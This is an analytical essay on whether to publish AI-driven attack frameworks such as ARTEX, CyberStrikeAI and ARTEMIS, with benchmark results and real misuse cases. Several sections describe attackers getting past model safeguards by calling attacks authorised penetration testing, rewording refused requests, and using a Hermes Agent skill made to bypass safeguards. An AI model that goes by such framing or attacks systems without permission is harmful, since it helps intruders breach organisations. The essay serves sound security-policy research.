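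The warning therefore probably led many people to copy the code. There is less evidence that it led them to use it. The number of new consoles had already reached 900 to 1,300 a week before the FBI's warning, and it stayed in that range after the post spread. Only 19% of consoles with a readable title had an English interface, compared with 80% in Chinese, so the translation that attracted all the forks can't account for most of the installations. But the data stop four days after the surge, and some of the people who copied ARTEX in November may have set it up later.

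The FBI still had reason to issue its notices, since they gave defenders specific advice and ARTEX had spread widely among attackers before the FBI named it. But the agency might have reached the same security teams without a post that millions of other people read.

### What the removal may still have done

The removal ended free updates from the person who knew the code best. Losing those updates probably matters less for an agent framework than for a tool like Mimikatz, because old code can get better results with a newer model, as Cochise did.

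Other people might also maintain ARTEX. The Hacker News cites an analysis by the security company ReversingLabs of 184 copies that operators had built from 11 forks. That is many more maintainers than PowerShell Empire seems to have had, although some forks may only change the name or language. It will take longer than two months to find out whether any of them adds important features.

The removal may also have harmed defenders. In its December notice, the FBI advises organisations to run automated tests on their own networks to find the routes to important systems before an attacker's agents do. ARTEX was a free tool for that kind of testing. A cautious administrator will hesitate to install an unofficial copy from a stranger, but a criminal may be less worried about the risk or better able to check the code.

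Withdrawing ARTEX earlier would have had a better chance of limiting its spread. Censys found that the South Korean attacker's folders had been open to the internet since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published. In mid-August, fewer than 10 new consoles were appearing each week, and there was no English translation. If someone had found the folders and told Autumn-27 then, the developer could have withdrawn ARTEX before most of its eventual users had heard of it. Some people would still have kept copies, but far fewer, and there would have been less demand for a replacement.

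That would have required a developer to give up a popular new project because of one reported attacker, without knowing how many more would follow. Someone would also have had to be looking for misuse. Autumn-27 acted within a day of CrowdStrike's public report, so most of the delay came before the developer had public evidence to act on.

### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI connects a language model to more than 100 offensive tools. Its abuse was publicly known long before it was withdrawn. Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* links it to the attacker behind a campaign that breached hundreds of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. The link was in the news by March 2026.

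The same coverage mentions research by the security company Team Cymru into the original developer's ties to the Chinese government, but the evidence in its report, *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, is circumstantial. The developer had shared the tool with a project run by Knownsec, a security company that reportedly works for China's security ministry and army. The developer had also claimed on GitHub to have received an award from a state vulnerability database, then deleted the reference. This suggests contact with state bodies but doesn't show that any of them commissioned CyberStrikeAI or directed attacks with it.

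ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September. On 26 November it announced that it was discontinuing the open-source version immediately. It said attackers around the world were increasingly using AI testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, to carry out attacks at a speed and scale that had been unimaginable until recently. The company had removed the project from GitHub and similar sites, and it warned users to question the safety of any forks. It still sells a closed edition with more advanced features, as part of a product called RedAgents, to "verified enterprises only".

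ThreatBook's concern may well be sincere, since reports of such attacks had multiplied that autumn. It also had a commercial reason to withdraw the free version, which competed with a product it was selling. Attackers' use of CyberStrikeAI had already been public for about six months, through the FortiGate reports, when ThreatBook bought the tool. The company then left the free version online for two more months.

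One attack that happened, or at least came to light, in the meantime targeted education organisations in several countries in Africa and Latin America. The Hacker News reports that researchers at the Russian company Kaspersky disclosed the campaign in November. After breaking in, the intruders used CyberStrikeAI to go from exploring the network to controlling the whole domain. The researchers pointed out that the implant on a victim's machine no longer just runs an operator's commands, because an agent can direct it without a person choosing each step.

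Before the withdrawal, CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars on GitHub. Some forks remained afterward, but nobody has published a count that would show whether use rose or fell. The scans used to count ARTEX end on 24 November, two days before ThreatBook's announcement.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had "almost doubled" since October. This gives some idea of the general trend, but the figure isn't specific to CyberStrikeAI, and reachable agents aren't necessarily attackers' agents. ARTEX, a leading framework, was withdrawn from GitHub around the start of that period, which evidently didn't stop the total from growing.

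Many users could soon replace either framework. Censys found at least 70 hosts running both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, and others with PentAGI, HexStrike AI or a similar tool called RedAmon. An attacker with two frameworks installed already has a substitute when the maker of one withdraws it. A gang that moved to Sliver after the Cobalt Strike takedowns may have had to learn a new program. Switching between agent frameworks should be easier because the user mostly writes instructions in ordinary language and can keep the same model.

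ThreatBook's closed edition will face the problems that Fortra had with Cobalt Strike, including theft and dishonest customers. Its checks on buyers can protect only the features that the free version lacks. Keeping those features out of public code is worthwhile if they make a large difference to attackers. But if the old version with a newer model does nearly as well, the checks will mainly affect honest buyers.

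### Who is responsible, and what a warning notice achieves

Autumn-27 said on 8 October that malicious actors had abused ARTEX, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The developer said the tool was for authorised testing within a defined scope. ThreatBook described attackers' use of CyberStrikeAI as part of a worldwide trend and said it had not taken its decision lightly.

Autumn-27's denial is more persuasive for the August attacks than it would have been for attacks after 7 October, had the developer left ARTEX online. As the history of Empire and Cobalt Strike shows, someone who publishes a dual-use tool can reasonably expect some abuse, but may not know how much. ThreatBook had less excuse for not knowing, because it is a security company and bought a tool that reporters had already connected to hundreds of breached firewalls.

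CyberStrikeAI's GitHub page carried a notice to use the tool "only on systems you own or are explicitly authorized to test". A notice like this can warn a student who doesn't realise that scanning a stranger's network may be a crime. It also records the maker's intentions and takes away a user's excuse of not having known.

The notice has no obvious effect on anyone who means to break in, and The Hacker News concludes that it did little to stop attackers. Nobody had to prove anything before downloading CyberStrikeAI, and none of the attacks described above looks like the work of a tester who misunderstood the rules. We can't know how many people the notice deterred, because they would have left no trace, but it clearly didn't deter those who carried out these attacks.

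Attackers also disguise their attacks as authorised security testing. The FBI says the models they favour will help with an attack if the user describes it as penetration testing, and the Cairn operators told their agents that every job had the client's approval. The December notice warns defenders that traffic from these attacks may carry labels such as "authorized" and "security-scan". A security team that trusts these labels may ignore an intrusion in progress.

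A framework could check that the user has permission to test a target instead of relying on the user's promise. Before testing a website, for example, it could require the owner to add a code to the site, which only someone who controls the site could do. An attacker could delete this check from an open-source framework in a few minutes, but not from one that runs on the supplier's own servers. Verifying the customer's identity, as ThreatBook says it does for the closed edition, doesn't establish permission, because a genuine company can still use the tool on somebody else's network.

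## ARTEMIS and other research agents: what their authors publish and withhold

Autumn-27 and ThreatBook withdrew their frameworks after attackers had used them. Academic researchers who build attack agents usually decide what to release before anyone has abused their work, and many explain the decision in an ethics statement at the end of the paper. These statements are the closest the field has to written release norms.

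### ARTEMIS on a live network

ARTEMIS (a different program from ARTEX) comes from researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents that can run in parallel, and a separate module checks each weakness before reporting it. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines while the network was in use. Ten security professionals tested the same network for about ten hours each, for a flat fee of $2,000. The researchers scored each weakness on how hard it was to find and exploit and how much damage it could do.

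They ran two versions of ARTEMIS and counted the first ten hours of each.

| | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | GPT-5 only |
|---|---|---|
| Rank among 15 scored entries | 2nd | 7th |
| Professionals outscored | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Valid findings | 9 of 11 (82%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Model cost per hour | $59 | $18 |

Press coverage tended to combine figures from the two versions. The headline of Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford’s AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) pairs the cheaper version's price with the more expensive version's rank. The $18 version beat only half the professionals, and the version that came second cost about $60 an hour, the rate the researchers give for a human tester. Neither price includes the researcher who watched every session, ready to stop it, or the university IT staff who monitored the network.

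ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than most of the ten professionals, eight of whom submitted no invalid findings. In one case it reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight professionals found a serious flaw in a web-based system for controlling Windows machines, but ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same system and moved on. Working through text helped it once, when it exploited an old server that would not load in the professionals' browsers.

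A normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks. The IT staff in this study also knew about the test and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent could compete with professionals at finding flaws, but weak evidence that it could do so without getting caught. Ten people on one network are also too few for a statistical test of the ranking.

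Anthropic's Claude Code and a research agent called MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS, running on the same models, did not, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its design and prompts. Anyone who downloads ARTEMIS therefore also gets a way around some of the model providers' safeguards.

### Four reasons for publishing it

Lin and colleagues published the code and gave four reasons: the agent is useful to defenders as well as attackers, it adds little risk beyond what others have already released, regulators need evidence, and scientific results need to be reproducible. They credit this reasoning to two earlier sets of tests for AI agents, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) and *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025).

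Dual use alone does little to justify publishing an agent, since Cobalt Strike is also dual-use and its owner vets customers. A stronger argument is that publishing widens access to security testing. Lin and colleagues argue that human testers are too expensive to employ continuously and that closed AI products are inaccessible to many organisations.

The need for evidence is a stronger reason to publish the results than to publish the agent. A regulator can read that ARTEMIS outscored nine professionals without everyone else being able to run it. The need for evidence also supports publishing tests, because governments and companies can use them on new models. *BountyBench* mentions that the AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had already used Cybench this way.

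Reproducibility is a good reason for releasing Cybench, whose tasks anyone can run again. It is a weaker reason for releasing ARTEMIS, because the university fixed the flaws in its network before the paper came out. Outsiders can run the agent but can't repeat the experiment. The researchers do hope to build copies of such networks in future.

The release is also hard to reverse. Another GitHub account hosts a copy of the Stanford Trinity project's *ARTEMIS* under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code. The copy's instructions explain how to choose a model but don't mention getting permission to test.

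### What other teams held back

Some earlier teams withheld their agents. Fang, Bindu and colleagues described their method in general terms in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) but left out the steps needed to reproduce it, because they thought the downsides of a public release outweighed the benefits. They told OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

Two months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024) reported that a GPT-4 agent could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when given the official description of each and up to five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7%. Fang and colleagues withheld the prompt from the public version of the paper but offered it on request.

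This choice made the result hard to check. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) disputed the paper's conclusions and pointed out that its authors had not released the prompts, the agent's code or the model's outputs. He considered the agent's ability to search the web critical. If the agent found a working exploit online, the 87% success rate would be weaker evidence of GPT-4's own ability, and readers would need the outputs to see whether that had happened.

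Withholding the agent probably also gave little protection. It was only 91 lines long, and the paper names the public framework behind it and lists its tools, so a competent programmer could have built something similar in a day or two. Sceptical readers still couldn't check what the original had done.

By contrast, *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) released everything, including logs that defenders could study. Its authors argued that criminals were already using language models. They also thought that models people could run on their own computers, without ethical safeguards, were not yet good enough for the attacks they studied.

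Two projects distinguish more finely between what to release and what to withhold. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can cause lasting physical effects through industrial controllers, plans to release its framework and cleaned-up prompts but withhold details that would let someone replay a successful attack. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOBILECYBENCH*, tested agents on 13 Android apps. They wrote 495 "probes", automatic checks for whether an attack has broken one of an app's security rules, such as the rule that no other app may change a phone's recorded location. The work uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws. The researchers released the probes and everything else needed to run the tests, but withheld the agents' exploits, their run logs and the packaged versions of flaws that were not yet public. They will add those packages as fixes come out.

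| Work | Released | Held back | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as Hackers* | Tests, agents and logs | Nothing | Defenders need to prepare, and criminals already use AI |
| Fang and colleagues | General design | Code, outputs and prompt (prompt available on request) | Ethical reasons |
| *Cybench* | Agent, tasks and data | Nothing | Benefits outweigh a small added risk |
| Lin and colleagues | ARTEMIS and study materials | Recordings of participants, for privacy | The same, plus wider access for defenders |
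| *PLCBench* | Framework and cleaned-up prompts | Details that make attacks replayable | Readers can check the findings without a ready-made attack |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test harness, apps, probes and five public flaws | Exploits, run logs and flaws not yet public | The withheld items would give attackers working exploits |

The last row is a limited precedent for ARTEMIS. Zhang and colleagues could use coordinated disclosure because each flaw had a maintainer who could fix it. They also had no new attack agent to withhold, since they tested existing coding agents.

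Most papers are less explicit. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025; revised 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced attack agents. Of these, 39% released the code and another 11% printed offensive prompts but not the code. Only four papers (7%) reported withholding or restricting the agent for security reasons, and 43% didn't mention availability. More than half acknowledged that attackers could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, while 91% described how the researchers kept the agent from causing damage during the experiment.

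These figures measure what authors wrote, and some authors may have taken precautions without mentioning them. Happe and Cito also publish attack agents themselves, so they are auditing their own field. Still, a paper that doesn't discuss release gives later authors no guidance on it, whatever the reason for the omission.

### Small risks that nobody adds up

*Cybench* argued in 2024 that its release added minimal risk because others, including Happe and Cito, had already published similar code. *BountyBench* repeated the argument in 2025 and cited *Cybench*. Lin and colleagues cited both papers, and Zhang and colleagues followed the same two in 2026. Percy Liang, Dan Boneh and Daniel Ho co-authored all four papers, so some of the earlier releases used to argue that a new one adds little risk are their own. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), from a different team, collects attacks that trick web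 agents with planted instructions. It similarly describes its "marginal uplift to an adversary" as small because the attack patterns were already in the literature.

The argument is sound for a tool that does the same job as an existing one, but ARTEMIS may not be such a tool. With GPT-5, it scored 53.2 points on the university network, while CyAgent, the agent released with Cybench, scored 19.4 with the same model. These are single runs, so the true gap could be smaller. But Lin and colleagues present ARTEMIS as a clear improvement in one section and as a minimal addition in another. Both could be true if the improvement helps defenders much more than attackers, though they don't try to show this.

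The argument that one more release adds little harm can mislead the field even when each author is right about their own release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers carry out 100 attacks a year if no good framework is public and 160 if at least one is. The first release adds 60 attacks a year, and the next nine authors can truthfully say that theirs add none. If all ten had held back, there would have been 60 fewer attacks a year. The first release accounts for all of this increase, whereas in the "boiling frog" problem each step adds a little.

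An author deciding alone can reasonably ask what difference one paper makes. A conference or funder sets rules for many papers, so it should consider their combined effect, including the benefit to defenders. None of the ethics statements above includes an estimate of that effect, and it would be unfair to expect one author to produce it.

### Were the prototypes too weak to matter?

*Cybench* also relied on the reassurance that agents at the time could not complete difficult tasks. Its best model solved 17.5% of the tasks unaided with the standard agent. By the time of the ARTEMIS study, the public results table showed the same agent solving 55% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Differences in how people ran the tests may explain part of the rise, but the comparison shows how quickly such a reassurance can become outdated. *Cybench* anticipated this and conceded that its release might speed up the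 arrival of stronger agents.

The reassurance in *LLMs as Hackers* has also become less convincing. In July 2026, Happe and colleagues cited research in which small models that people can run themselves achieved competitive results. They also wrote that recent progress had weakened the common claim that prototypes are too ineffective for real attacks. They cited JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model, as an example of misuse.

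The break-ins with Cairn and ARTEX that autumn largely refute the claim that attack agents in general are too weak to matter, even if the researchers' own agents have done no harm so far. The break-ins don't show that academic prototypes contributed. None of the five frameworks CISA named comes from the papers discussed here, although CISA gave only examples, and attackers can borrow a published idea without using the code.

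Happe and Cito found that only two of 54 papers said future models would increase the potential for abuse.

### Staged release and defensive agents

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, want researchers to build stronger attack agents but share them much less freely. They consider AI-driven attacks inevitable and think defenders need to see them coming. Their proposal has three parts:

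1. Researchers test each version of an attack agent on standard measures and assign it to a tier, which determines where and how it may operate.
2. Attack agents run only in audited "cyber ranges", isolated copies of real systems that log everything the agent does.
3. Researchers use the results to train agents that detect and repair flaws, and release only those.

For example, an attack agent might break into a copy of a hospital's appointment system. The researchers would turn the log of the attack into a suggested patch and a test of whether the patch works, then use these to train a repair agent. The hospital would receive the repair agent but not the attack agent.

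*BountyBench* gives some reason to think such specialisation is possible. In its tests, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model repaired 90% of the flaws but exploited only 47.5%. That is still a high exploitation rate for a programming tool, so labelling an agent defensive would not be enough without limits on what it can do.

The tiers depend on tests that can miss large differences between agents. On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a gap that ARTEMIS's developers attributed to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent. A tier based on Cybench would have treated the two agents alike. A user could also connect a newer model to an agent and make it too capable for its tier within months.

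Elsewhere in the paper, Zhuo and colleagues raise another objection to their own proposal. They argue that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available", because people leak, copy or rebuild the models. The proposal can still work if the restricted agent is hard to rebuild. That may be true of an agent whose model has had expensive special training, which they expect to be the next stage, but it isn't true of 91 lines of code around somebody else's model.

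Much of the harm would fall on small defenders. A school could not pay for a cyber range as a bank could, and a repair agent might miss the school's most important weaknesses. Many of the Cairn break-ins exploited default passwords and old flaws on real networks. An agent that repairs source code may never detect a forgotten server with a default password, while an attack agent could find it in an afternoon. A school that can't use an attack agent still needs someone to run one for it.

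Outside researchers would also be unable to replicate results, as Rohlf did with GPT-4's 87%. Conferences could help by having a few reviewers run restricted agents inside the range and report whether they get the same results. This would reassure readers about a particular paper, but it wouldn't let anyone build on the code.

### Recommendations to tool-makers

Happe and colleagues ask for less. They want tool-makers to:

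- keep logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did;
- name the exact models they tested, and test at least two, so that readers can separate the framework's contribution from the model's;
- publish a safety review that says which actions the framework should refuse, which it can't reliably refuse because the model's behaviour is unpredictable, and how someone might modify it.

They also want researchers to prioritise defence and put attack components behind controlled access when a project develops both. They say a person should oversee the agent outside closed test environments. They want conferences to require a structured assessment of possible misuse, including whether attackers or defenders gain more from the work and whether a release can be undone.

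These steps are easy for a small team, and the second would improve the science whatever its effect on security. But they do more to prevent accidents than to stop attackers, who can delete the logging and approve every action the agent proposes. Happe and colleagues acknowledge this limit of human oversight, which they call a safety measure rather than a security measure.

The recommendations also leave the main decision open. Some ethical traditions favour restricted deployment and others favour open publication, and Happe and colleagues say they don't aim to resolve the conflict. Those recommendations that do call for controlled access face the earlier objections about small defenders and replication, and they also require someone to manage access for years. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026), for example, says that any release of an attack agent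 "requires strict access control". Fortra has staff to vet customers, but a university lab may have one doctoral student who leaves after graduating.

Written assessments can easily become a formality. The machine learning conference NeurIPS asks authors whether their paper describes safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. *KaliBench* (2026), a test of how well models use the tools in Kali Linux, answers yes and refers readers to an appendix. That may be adequate for such a test, but the same answer would satisfy the form for a far more dangerous release. Happe and Cito expect the ethics rules that security conferences introduced for 2026 to have the same weakness, because authors can meet most of them by describing harms without reducing any. They suggest asking directly about the terms of release and advice for defenders.

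Conference rules also apply only to people who want to publish papers. The developers of Cairn and ARTEX posted their code on GitHub without needing a reviewer's approval. A stricter academic norm could still slow the spread of new methods, since independent developers can read papers too, but it would burden the people most willing to explain what they are doing.

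## Coding agents and Hermes Agent: how much the framework adds to the model

Withholding an attack agent protects people only if attackers do much worse without it. Many already have a possible substitute in everyday coding agents, which write a script, run it, read the output and try again. Much web hacking consists of the same steps. If a coding agent can break into systems about as well as a purpose-built attack framework running the same model, restricting the framework will do little to protect people.

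### Coding agents on 104 web challenges

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested this on the XBOW benchmark, a public set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. Each application hides a piece of text called a flag, which an agent can reach only by exploiting the weakness. The researchers planted a new random flag before every run, so a model couldn't repeat one from its training data. They gave each agent the application's address, the same tools and a spending limit.

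They started with three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5, with a limit of 75 cents per challenge, and attempted the whole set twice.

| Agent | Solved in first pass | Solved in second pass | Solved in at least one | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | $12.00 |

Adding security instructions didn't help. With a detailed security prompt, Codex solved 64 challenges the first time and 58 the second. With a different security prompt, it solved 60 and then 68. Both versions cost more than Codex with its ordinary prompt.

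The researchers then compared Codex's results with the published results of two specialised frameworks. MAPTA divides the work among a coordinator, a worker and a validator that checks each exploit. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, a memory, and a method for estimating which lines of attack are worth pursuing.

| Specialised framework | Model | Its success rate | Codex, average pass | Gap | Codex, two passes combined |
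|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

The specialised frameworks did better on a single attempt, but running Codex twice was enough to catch up. Two Codex passes with GPT-5 cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's single pass. The two passes still cost only 53 cents per application, and an attacker could save money by rerunning only the failures.

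The gaps are approximate. Dhakal and colleagues took the specialised frameworks' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the frameworks, about 40 of the applications needed repairs to work, and budgets differed. Each model had only two Codex passes, so the smaller gap could be due to chance.

The choice of coding agent mattered more than the specialised security features. With the same model, Codex beat OpenCode by 14 percentage points and Pi by 17, although OpenAI designed Codex for its own models, which may have given it an advantage. So the framework does add to the model, but much of what it adds is available in an ordinary programming tool that nobody proposes to withhold.

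### The same framework with newer models

Dhakal and colleagues also kept Codex the same and changed the model.

| Model | Average success rate | Challenges solved in only one of two passes | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 22 | $27.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 18 | $50.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 6 | $69.53 |

The newer models added 25 points, more than twice the gap between Codex and MAPTA. Their higher spending limits might explain some of the gain, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for 75 cents or less each, more than GPT-5 solved in two passes combined.

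The 16- to 25-fold improvement that Happe and colleagues report for Cochise is hard to compare with the Codex result, because Codex began at 67% and could not have improved even 1.5-fold. A hypothetical framework that began at 4% could improve 20-fold and reach 80%. The earlier Cochise results also came from a previous version of the tool, so changes to the framework may account for some of the improvement.

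Better models can also do without specialised tools that their predecessors needed. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its current models could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines using only standard, open-source tools, whereas earlier generations needed a custom toolkit. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the toolkit on only a minority of the test networks, so the toolkit may still have been useful on the rest.

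### Experiments where the framework mattered more

Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, tested five frameworks with the same model on 33 Cybench challenges. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex solved 15 each, while CAI, a specialised security framework, solved 7. The researchers work for the company behind CAI, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But CAI stops after 100 rounds or $10 on any challenge, and its runs cost $727 in total, compared with $1,713 for Codex and $5,122 for Claude Code. Some of the difference in results may reflect how long each framework ran.

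The framework made a difference of up to 24 percentage points in this experiment, almost as much as the newer models made in Codex. The researchers chose a mid-level model because they expected a leading one to solve the easier challenges with any framework, which would hide the differences. If they are right, the framework matters less as models improve, at least on tasks that a strong model can solve easily.

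They also had agents with different frameworks work on the same challenge and share their findings on a common board, much as Cairn's agents do. These agents solved 19 challenges, compared with 17 when they worked in parallel without communicating. This is some evidence that Cairn's board helps, though a difference of two challenges could be luck.

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* tested five ways of organising agents and three models in 600 runs against 20 small vulnerable programs. The share of runs that found and proved the weakness ranged from 36.7% to 64.2% depending on how the agents were organised, but only from 47.5% to 52.0% depending on the model.

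This doesn't necessarily contradict the Codex results, because the experiment compared three models from rival companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) that performed about equally well. It therefore can't show what a much better model would have added. The ways of organising agents scored differently because the best one ran three agents independently and kept the best result, while the worst pursued only its planner's first guess. A single agent working through a list of guesses scored 50.8%. Anyone can run an agent three times, so withholding a framework wouldn't deprive attackers of the best method's advantage.

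None of these experiments tests several frameworks with successive generations of the same model. Such a test would show whether a good framework adds a fixed amount or adds less as the model improves.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Each XBOW application has a known kind of weakness, and the agent is given the application's address. A real attacker first has to find a company's systems, many of which may have no usable flaw. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark also omits active defences and attacks across several machines. A framework's memory and planning might help more in these conditions. For example, ARTEMIS's lead over a simpler agent was negligible on Cybench but large on a real university network.

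Success rates also leave out the cost of failure. With GPT-5.5, failed challenges cost an average of $3.47 and successful ones 44 cents. Attackers on the open internet fail far more often than GPT-5.5 did on the benchmark, so a framework that gives up early on hopeless targets could save them a lot of money without improving its benchmark score.

These tests also don't measure how many people can use a framework or how many targets one person can manage. Cairn and ARTEX come with control panels for running many attacks. Someone with only a coding agent would have to build something similar, though the agent could help. Litvak found that attackers avoided powerful tools that were hard to use, which suggests that convenience matters even when it doesn't affect whether a particular attack succeeds.

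The benchmark may also exaggerate how much newer models add. Its challenges are public, so models may have learned about them in training, and newer models have had more opportunity to do so. The flags are random, so models couldn't have learned those in training.

### DeepSeek in Hermes Agent

In July 2026, about three months before its report on Cairn, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking operator who ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, a general-purpose, open-source agent, and controlled it through Telegram. Hermes came with a skill for getting around models' safeguards, so it wasn't entirely neutral. The operator had added two more skills, one for exploiting a kind of web terminal and one for searching FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines.

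Unit 42 recovered a session from May in which it found no instructions after the initial task. The agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and found 84 installations. One was running a vulnerable version, but the exploit failed because it needed a setting that the target didn't have.

The agent then abandoned Langflow and looked for a better target. It compared how many installations ten product families had and searched GitHub for popular new exploits. It settled on n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, which had more than 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three running vulnerable versions. This attack failed too, because the exploit needed a form that anyone could open, and the forms the agent found required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other targets without success.

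The operator did better by hand, using ordinary scanners and scripts to steal data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler and to run commands on 11 servers running the programming tool Marimo. The operator was a self-described security researcher, so the successful attacks came from someone who already had relevant skills.

Unit 42 argues that the agent came close, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That may be true, but a careful attacker would have checked what the n8n exploit required before choosing it. The agent chose it based on its severity score and its 258 stars on GitHub. Unit 42 also says that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting analysis in minutes. That seems exaggerated, since the agent only checked the versions of about 40 machines, which an ordinary scanner can also do quickly. It was more unusual that the agent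 switched to a different product without being told to.

The agent also revealed the operation. In response to a command from the operator, it started a file server in the operator's home directory, which exposed the target lists, passwords for AI services and session logs to the internet.

### Fourteen companies and vague instructions

The attacker in the other case was more successful, though apparently less skilled. According to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS, he had broken into a server and was using it for further attacks. The server's owner found his files and passed them to OALABS. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

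Claude did most of the work in the attacks. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker preferred vague instructions such as "recon this". The agent then researched the target's exposed services, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, checked that it had gained access and collected data. It also wrote a report on each successful attack, estimating what the stolen data might be worth.

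The attacker still had to choose targets, obtain servers and decide what to do with the data. He also had to present the work as authorised testing and occasionally reword a request that a model had refused. He had copied his Claude installation from a software developer's compromised machine and kept other stolen installations in his files, so he wasn't a complete beginner. But he made some very basic mistakes, such as asking Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name, location and education history.

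| | Hermes Agent with DeepSeek | Claude Code and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent supplied | Choice of products to attack, search for targets, attempts with public exploits | Research, exploit code, break-ins, data collection and estimates of the data's value |
| What the person supplied | Setup, extra skills and the initial task; separately, all the successful attacks | Targets, servers, stolen AI installations and a cover story |
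| Confirmed result | No break-ins by the agent; data theft from three organisations and commands on 11 servers by hand | At least 14 companies breached; no evidence that he made money |

This table is not enough to show that Claude is a better attacker than DeepSeek. OALABS had more than 1,000 sessions, while the DeepSeek result comes from one. The attackers also chose different targets, and nobody has reported how many companies withstood the amateur's attacks. DeepSeek models were later used with Cairn in successful break-ins.

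An expert in a hurry might also write vague prompts, so they don't prove a lack of skill either, though the attacker's other mistakes make OALABS's judgement more plausible. Whatever his ability, he breached these companies with ordinary coding agents, so restricting the release of attack frameworks would probably not have protected them.

### Unpredictable behaviour, impact and users

Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents differ from older attack tools because three things have become "indeterminate", meaning that a maker can't specify them in advance:

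- **Behaviour.** A conventional scanner follows written rules, while an agent may take different actions each time, for reasons nobody can fully reconstruct.
- **Impact.** An exploit targets a particular flaw, but an agent pursues a general goal with whatever tools it has. A malicious website could even plant instructions that redirect it to another target.
- **Users.** Older tools required training, which limited who could use them. An agent can do much of the technical work for someone who lacks it.

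They accept that each of these has precedents. Metasploit, for example, made exploits available to more people, but it offered a fixed set of modules and attacked only what its operator chose. They think limits on two of the three can make up for uncertainty about the other, but not when all three become uncertain.

Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who publishes an agent with the best safeguards available. A newer model later gets around the safeguard that keeps the agent from attacking systems outside an agreed test, so the framework becomes more dangerous although its code hasn't changed. They think it would be unfair to blame the developer if nobody could reasonably have foreseen this.

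In the Codex results, such a change took an unchanged agent from failing a third of the challenges to failing fewer than a tenth. But the results also weaken the developer's excuse, because someone who publishes an attack agent today can expect future models to be more capable, even if they may not know how one will get around a safeguard.

It's less clear that the three kinds of uncertainty increase together. With GPT-5, Codex solved 22 challenges in one pass but not the other. With GPT-5.5 that number fell to 6, so its results became more predictable as it became more capable. This is partly because GPT-5.5 failed few challenges, which left less room for its results to vary. It may also have reached the same flag by different routes, but an agent can still become more reliable as it becomes more dangerous.

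The damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it can reach. The Hermes agent could search the whole internet, and it moved from Langflow to n8n on its own. On an isolated practice network, Cochise can attack only the machines there, however good its model becomes. A supplier that runs an agent on its own servers could restrict it to systems whose owners have given permission. This would limit the damage even if the agent behaved unpredictably and its users were inexperienced, so limits on one dimension can still compensate for the others.

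The evidence on users is limited. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a Cisco Talos study of prompt histories that hackers accidentally exposed online. Attackers of all skill levels were using AI to develop attacks and find exploitable flaws, but this doesn't mean that beginners did as well as experts. The 14-company case shows that a person with modest skills can do serious harm, but it doesn't show that skill no longer matters.

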